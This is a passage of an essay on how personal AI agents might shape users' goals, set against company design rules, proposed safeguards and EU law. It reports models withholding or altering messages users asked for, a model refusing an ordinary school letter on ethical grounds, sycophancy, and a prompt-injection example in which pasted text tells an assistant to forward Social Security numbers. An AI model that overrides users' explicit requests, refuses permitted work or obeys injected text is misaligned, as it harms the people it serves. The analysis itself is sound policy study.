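Wolf's standard is harder to apply early in a project. If Ruth finds rehearsals tedious in her third month, neither she nor her agent can tell yet whether she is still learning to hear the music or will never like it. If the agent dropped whatever bored her, she could never aspire to anything difficult, but if it always urged her to persist, she could waste years.

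### Wanting less and measuring the wrong thing

People may also come to want only what seems available to them. Philosophers call these wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's standard example, in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Ruth assumes the cathedral choir would turn her down. If her agent makes the same assumption and never mentions auditions, she may decide that cathedral music is pompous. She will then be satisfied with her options, and a satisfaction survey won't show that anything is missing.

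Adjusting to limits is often sensible. A singer who damages her voice might deliberately develop an interest in conducting. Elster distinguished this kind of deliberate change from changes that happen without the person's awareness. Making the missing option available can help to tell the two apart. If the cathedral invited Ruth to audition and she suddenly stopped finding its music pompous, her dislike was probably sour grapes.

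An agent can also distort a goal by measuring it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes people whose values are rich or still developing. Value capture happens when they adopt a simplified version of those values, often a number, without changing it, and it dominates their decisions. Two friends of one of his relatives took their Fitbits, which count steps, on a long European vacation with her. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and canceled dinners when they had not met their daily targets.

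People may not notice this change, because they can keep describing their values in the same words. Ruth might still say she loves singing with others. But if her agent displayed a streak of 30 rehearsals, she might go to the next one with a cold to keep the streak going, and infect the other altos.

Nguyen thinks that even people who consent to value capture lose the chance to fit their values to themselves. He compares value capture to accepting a software license, which the user can take or leave but can't adjust. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to progress up the sport's difficulty scale and was miserable. He started looking for elegant climbs instead, and came home from his trips happy. He could make this change because he noticed how climbing made him feel.

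This gives Ruth a practical reason to help shape her own goals, since she experiences directly whether they suit her. The reason applies to real agents because they can only estimate what will make her happiest. It doesn't justify rejecting the earring, which already knows this about its wearer.

A personal agent might reduce value capture. Nguyen traces rigid metrics to large institutions, which need measures they can compare and add up across many people. An agent that serves one person could record her goal in her own words and revise it with her. But the company behind the agent still has to compare versions of the agent across millions of users, perhaps by counting accepted suggestions. The agent could then simplify Ruth's goals to suit that count without her seeing a score.

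### How an agent differs from a parent or teacher

People have always shaped each other's options, and many of these worries apply to that influence too. Parents choose a child's town and school before she can object. Schools decide which instruments she can try, and employers later decide how she spends most of her day. Nguyen and Pettigrew both accept that people's values begin with other people. Nguyen came to love jazz because a friend talked him into it. If this kind of influence is compatible with running one's own life, advice from an agent can be too.

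Deciding without help can also go badly. Nguyen avoided most physical activity for two decades because he thought exercise meant running on a treadmill, and a good agent might have introduced him to climbing at 15. The earring's defender, who has depression, says he wants treatment and sees no value in struggling to be happy. Simo and a commenter on *Sadly, the whispering earring*, a post that compares relying on Claude to wearing the earring, both point out that rich people already have human assistants. It would be odd to object to such help only when everyone else could afford it.

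No adviser can be neutral, because something has to come first in a list, and Pettigrew cites experiments in which people tended to favor whichever option they met first. If Ruth's agent stayed silent to avoid influencing her, her video feed might determine how she spent the evening. But listing choirs first because Ruth wants to sing is easier to defend than listing pottery first to earn a commission.

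These replies show that a good life doesn't have to be free of influence, but not that an agent's influence is as safe as a parent's. One difference is scale. A mother with a prejudice against singing affects a few children, and their friends' mothers have other prejudices. A similar bias in one agent could affect millions of people, and Ruth's neighbors might not notice it because they would be getting the same advice.

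Commercial interest is another difference, though not an absolute one, since parents may want a doctor in the family and employers want profits. But workers know roughly what their employer gains from them, whereas Ruth may not know which of her pastimes earn money for her agent's maker. She would also find it harder to allow for an agent's bias than for a person's. Schiller and colleagues point out that a human assistant has a position in the world, while an AI assistant has none apart from its user's. If Ruth's mother advises her against joining a choir, Ruth can take into account that her mother once left one after a quarrel, but her agent has no such history for her to consider.

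An agent may also advise someone for much longer than a teacher does. A teacher's influence usually fades when the course ends, and a parent's when the child leaves home, but an agent's role has no natural end. Good teachers also want their students to outgrow them. Nguyen suspects that the friend who introduced him to jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had still valued it in exactly the way she did. A company that sells subscriptions to an agent has little reason to want its users to outgrow it. Schiller and colleagues worry that assistants could make people's preferences more rigid, because predictable users are easier to serve, or keep adapting to people to hold their attention. They think commercial incentives might favor a mixture of the two.

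A long relationship with no planned end isn't always dangerous. Some marriages last 50 years, and husbands and wives change what each other wants, but both have to live with the results. If Ruth's husband talks her into joining a choir, he will spend his Tuesday evenings alone. The company behind her agent would have much less to lose if the agent's advice turned out badly.

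## Stated design rules and proposed safeguards

If Ruth's agent gives her bad advice, she bears most of the consequences, so it matters what rules the company behind it has set for itself and who can enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published statements of what their AI systems should aim for. OpenAI and Anthropic give some guidance on what to do when a user's habits conflict with her stated aims, but Meta doesn't.

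### When habits and aims conflict

OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But the company also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, and it expects satisfied users to keep subscribing. Return visits are a fair sign of usefulness for someone with a steady supply of separate tasks, but they could be misleading in Ruth's case. If she joined a choir and heard about everything else from the other singers, she would open the app less.

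"What they came for" is also a better standard for judging a single visit than a year of use. If Ruth asks for a series to watch and finds one, the visit succeeds by that standard, even though she skipped rehearsal.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, addresses this conflict more directly. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to speak up briefly and respectfully if a conversation seems to be heading against the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user who is tired of missing promotions plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. They had earlier mentioned that they were saving for a home and wanted a stable income. OpenAI's preferred reply mentions the home and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI classes a reply that just supplies the letter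 as a violation.

A good friend might do the same, but the reminder in OpenAI's rule favors the older goal. In Yang's experiment, people were much less likely to carry out their new decision if the assistant first asked, even politely, whether they wanted its opinion. The person may also have dropped the plan to buy a home months ago without telling the assistant.

The assistant should also assume that users want to learn and improve themselves unless it has evidence to the contrary, so someone who has never mentioned an ambition may get a mild push toward one. Ruth might welcome that, but a neighbor who wants to sit in his garden might not. The rule about long-term goals has the lowest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority, so context, including the user's history, can override it. This protects the neighbor but helps Ruth less, because a winter of ignored reminders could count as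 a reason to stop reminding her.

OpenAI's rule that the assistant must never become annoying or persistent was written for conversations. An agent that runs for years also has to decide how often to raise a subject. One reminder after two missed rehearsals probably meets that standard and 30 in a winter wouldn't, but the rule doesn't settle the cases in between. OpenAI is clearer about actions. The assistant can advise a user on how to handle a difficult colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, Ruth's agent shouldn't promise the conductor that she will be there next week.

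Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgment. It says Claude should consider what the person is asking for, the goals behind the request, any unstated standards, the person's right to run their own life, and their long-term well-being. It doesn't rank these. If Claude disagrees with a request, it can voice concerns but should still respect the person's wishes.

Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, where people return because the friend adds something to their lives. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if they have said they want to improve. Under this rule, Claude could keep planning Ruth's weeks for decades unless she had said she wanted to get better at planning, or Claude had some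 other reason to think the dependence was bad for her.

This is the closest any of the three companies comes to serving ideal preferences. But Claude has to guess what Ruth would endorse, and Anthropic also warns it against assuming too much about what people "really" want. One sentence she typed in the fall suggests she would endorse a push toward choir, but she then missed rehearsals through the winter, which suggests she would not. After ten years, the agent would also have partly shaped what she endorses on reflection.

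In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg defines alignment as making agents share a person's goals and values, not the company's, within legal and safety limits. He objects to companies imposing their own values, and says that one leading model refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. That is a good argument against moralizing, but it doesn't help an agent whose user has conflicting goals.

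Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values. Ruth, for example, wants to stay in tonight, hopes to learn the alto part by December, would like to be a singer, and values other people's company. An agent could share her goals by acting on any of these. Zuckerberg's essay contains no rule for choosing among them, so the choice would depend on how Meta trained and tested the agent.

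### Whether an outsider could check

OpenAI has made some of its rules fairly easy to test. Anyone can give a model the resignation request and read the reply. In March 2026, alongside *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI released test scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. It also published a chart of how well its models comply with each section. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the document fully, partly because the document usually describes behavior that OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months.

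People can also follow changes to the rules in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The notes summarize a December 2025 update, mainly about teenagers, and an August 2026 update that, among other changes, added a section on being clear about what the assistant can do. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule about long-term goals.

OpenAI's commercial commitments are harder to check. The Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI, and neither users nor outside developers can override this. For instance, if a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. Testers can check whether it does. But OpenAI also says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Outsiders could verify this only by seeing how OpenAI trains its models,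 and the company would also have to decide which time counts as beneficial.

The Model Spec covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory. OpenAI could therefore follow every rule in the Spec and still use a separate program to decide when a dot texts Ruth, and judge that program by how often she texts back.

Yang's experiments show that outsiders can check some of a model's behavior against its developer's stated rules. Anthropic tells Claude to voice its concerns and then respect the user's wishes, but Claude usually withheld the message about Alex. That looks like a breach, though the decision affected Alex as well as the executive and so wasn't purely about the user's own life. GPT-5.5 always wrote the message but sometimes changed its content, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's instruction to follow explicit requests without overstepping. Each test took one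 long conversation, and checking whether Claude has been a trusted friend to someone for ten years would require a very different kind of test.

Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This gives people other than Zuckerberg a say in whether a model is safe to release, but it doesn't cover which activities Muse suggests to users, such as whether it tells Ruth about the library choir.

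Zuckerberg's other check is adoption. He argues that people won't trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinize agents, the companies will have solved alignment with individuals. But feeds also have billions of users, and they still rank by engagement. Claude's users gave more approval than usual to conversations that might weaken their own judgment, and people in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues kept trusting assistants that held them back. Wide adoption would therefore show only that people found agents worth keeping, not that the companies had solved alignment.

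### Agents that work for the user

Company rules are meant to restrain a system that the company still controls, but the philosopher Seth Lazar would prefer to change whom the system works for. In *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), he proposes replacing a platform's recommender with "Attention Guardians", agents built on language models that choose what a person sees. He makes a fuller case in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere*, written with Luke Thorburn, Tian Jin and Luca Belli.

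A conventional recommender needs records of millions of people's behavior, which the platform holds. A language model can read the choir's notice, compare it with what Ruth has said she wants, and explain its reasoning to her. Since it doesn't need those records, someone with nothing to gain from Ruth's viewing time could run it instead of the platform.

The most immediate obstacle is access. Lazar expects the big platforms to block agents from browsing on people's behalf, much as some retailers blocked shopping agents in 2026. He sees more promise in social networks that run on open protocols, shared technical rules that let outsiders build their own ways of reading posts. Such networks wouldn't help Ruth if the library choir posted only on Facebook.

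Cost is another problem, because a language model needs far more computing power to read a post than a feed's lightweight first model needs to score one. Suppose reading a post costs a hundredth of a cent. An agent could read 10,000 posts a day for a dollar, but reading 100 million would cost $10,000. It would need someone else to make the first rough selection, which might leave out the choir.

An agent that reads everything can also be manipulated by what it reads. In an example from OpenAI, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a line telling the assistant to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to treat such text as a command. But a pottery studio could write advertising for agents that contains no hidden command, such as a web page full of claims that pottery is ideal for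 people who live alone and have Tuesdays free.

Lazar also expects an agent to learn people's values by talking openly with them. This is better than guessing from clicks, but Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that asking people what they want partly creates the answer. People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. They can also rank the same options differently depending on whether they are choosing, rating or pricing them. So an agent could influence Ruth's goals just by how it asked about them.

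Developers have built partial versions. The iAgent system mentioned earlier re-orders a platform's own list, which avoids the work of searching. Bonsai, a research system from 2025, builds feeds on the social network Bluesky from a user's written instructions. The 15 people who tested it found new material and filtered out unwanted posts, but this took more effort than they were used to. Commercial agents remove most of that effort and could do much of what Lazar describes, but Muse belongs to a company that runs some of the world's largest feeds.

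### Other safeguards and what they would cost

Commissions might tilt an agent toward pottery, so its maker could instead receive the same payment whatever Ruth chose. Suppose 50 of every 100 users take up pottery and earn the company $20 each, or $1,000 in total. A flat fee of $10 a person would raise the same amount and give the company no reason to prefer pottery. But the 50 people who sing or go for walks would now pay for suggestions they used to get free. Without wages, some of them might not have $10 to spare. Unless the state paid for them, the poorest people would keep the agents that earn commissions. Under a flat fee, the company would also still have an incentive to make its customers dependent.

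To limit lock-in, people should be able to inspect, reset and move their agent's memory. If Ruth could read her agent's notes, she might find that it never mentions concerts because of something she said years ago. But she would have to suspect that something was missing before she looked. A full reset would remove the old note without any searching, but it would also delete the notes about her back trouble and her sister's birthday.

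A better design might keep facts until someone corrects them but let notes about tastes expire unless the person renews them. OpenAI already has a similar rule for actions. Every grant of autonomy must include a timer, and when it runs out the assistant has to stop until the user confirms a new one. If notes about tastes expired this way, Ruth would have to spend a few minutes confirming the ones that were still true.

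Ruth could leave a bad agent more easily if she could move her notes to another company's agent. But the new agent would then start with the old picture of her, so if she wanted to change direction, she might do better without the notes. Moving them would also require a common format and a safe way to transfer very private information. There may be no notes to move if companies develop the self-updating model that Hassabis hopes for.

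Several competing agents could reveal what any one of them leaves out. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of omitting the library choir. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both omit it is 9%. If both rely on the same directory of local groups, the chance could still be 30%. Ruth would also have to pay for two agents, or let two companies read her email.

Meta relies heavily on this safeguard. Zuckerberg argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. In court, however, the lawyers oppose each other and a judge decides, while two agents advising Ruth would both be trying to please her. Competition works best against faults that users can see for themselves, and it could make flattery worse if people choose the agent that flatters them, as a small majority did in the experiment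 by Ibrahim and colleagues.

A regular review of goals would help with outdated aims and slow drift. Twice a year, for instance, the agent could show Ruth what she had said she wanted and what she had done, and ask what she wanted next. The research Kanwal and Tran collect suggests that the timing would affect her answer. People often make patient plans for the distant future and reverse them when the moment comes, so she might recommit to choir at a Sunday review and give it up on a wet Tuesday.

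People also tend to persist with something that isn't working because they have already put a lot into it. If a page displayed Ruth's 60 rehearsals, she might stay in a choir she would be better off leaving. An agent that chose the day of the review and the figures shown could therefore strongly influence the result. People could instead do the review with a friend or a fixed questionnaire, but that would be less convenient, and many would probably click through a questionnaire without thinking.

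Introductions to human groups would give people other sources of advice and company. Two current company rules have a related aim, but neither requires an agent to introduce Ruth to anyone. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec. The section forbids the assistant to form any relationship that undermines a person's ability or desire to have relationships with other people, and users can't switch this rule off. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to show that it cares about their having other support too.

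Some evidence suggests that software can bring people together. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people in a network, and cooperation increased across the whole network. The agents did this by changing who dealt with whom, so a company that made introductions on a large scale would have considerable power over a town's social life. Much of the work of handling those introductions would fall on the groups. The library choir needs altos, but its conductor has no staff to deal with 200 strangers whose agents all suggested it in the same week. Agents could reduce this work by first asking the choir how many newcomers it could take.

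Even with all these safeguards in place, finding out whether people's lives had gone better would take outside audits that followed them for years. Such audits would be expensive and could conflict with privacy. For example, the encrypted version of Muse that Meta plans would also keep auditors from seeing what it had suggested to Ruth. She could volunteer her records, but people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

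Auditors might not need to read any conversations. If a company assigned two versions of its agent at random and told the auditors who had which, the auditors could survey both groups a few years later about what they had taken up, whether they were still doing it and whom they had met through it. The results would show which version worked better, but not whether either was better than having no agent. Companies have little reason to volunteer for an audit that might embarrass them, so a law would probably have to require it.

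### What European law covers

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on recommendation, but it wrote many of them with feeds in mind. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, assess the risks their systems pose to society, pay for yearly independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data.

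These duties would be a good starting point for auditing agents, but they probably don't apply to most of what a personal agent does. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. An agent that suggests a choir to Ruth in a private message doesn't obviously disseminate anything to the public. Its web search might count as a search engine, and very large search engines have many of the same duties as very large platforms. The option without profiling would be of little use in any case, since people get a personal agent because they want help tailored to them.

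The AI Act covers agents because it applies to AI systems in general. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the techniques impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that distort behavior harmfully by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, which could matter to people who have lost their incomes. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

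The ban on manipulation covers effects as well as intentions, and the act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, but the ban would rarely help Ruth. If her agent steered her to pottery for the commission and she came to love it, she would have trouble showing significant harm. The compulsive game is a stronger case, particularly if she spent her savings on it. But a regulator would still have to show that the agent had used a manipulative technique and that she would have chosen differently without it, and there is no record of what she would have chosen.

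Consumer law fills part of the gap. It bans misleading and aggressive practices by any business that sells to the public, and it requires companies to disclose when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. An ordinary commission that every seller pays may not count as such a payment, even if it gives the agent's maker a reason to favor things that cost money.

European data protection law supports inspecting and moving an agent's memory. People can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, have mistakes corrected, and in many cases have it erased. They can also take data they have provided to another company, but regulators read this right as not covering conclusions the company has drawn. Ruth could probably transfer her statement that she wants to sing, but not her agent's inference that she gives up hobbies after six weeks.

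The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to close some gaps in consumer law. In 2024 the European Commission reviewed the existing rules and found that they dealt poorly with manipulative design, addictive features and some kinds of personalization. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025, and its 2026 work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states then have to agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt, so the act is unlikely to bind anyone for several years. Much of the debate has been about features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, and a ban on those wouldn't affect an agent that sends Ruth one well-chosen message a day.
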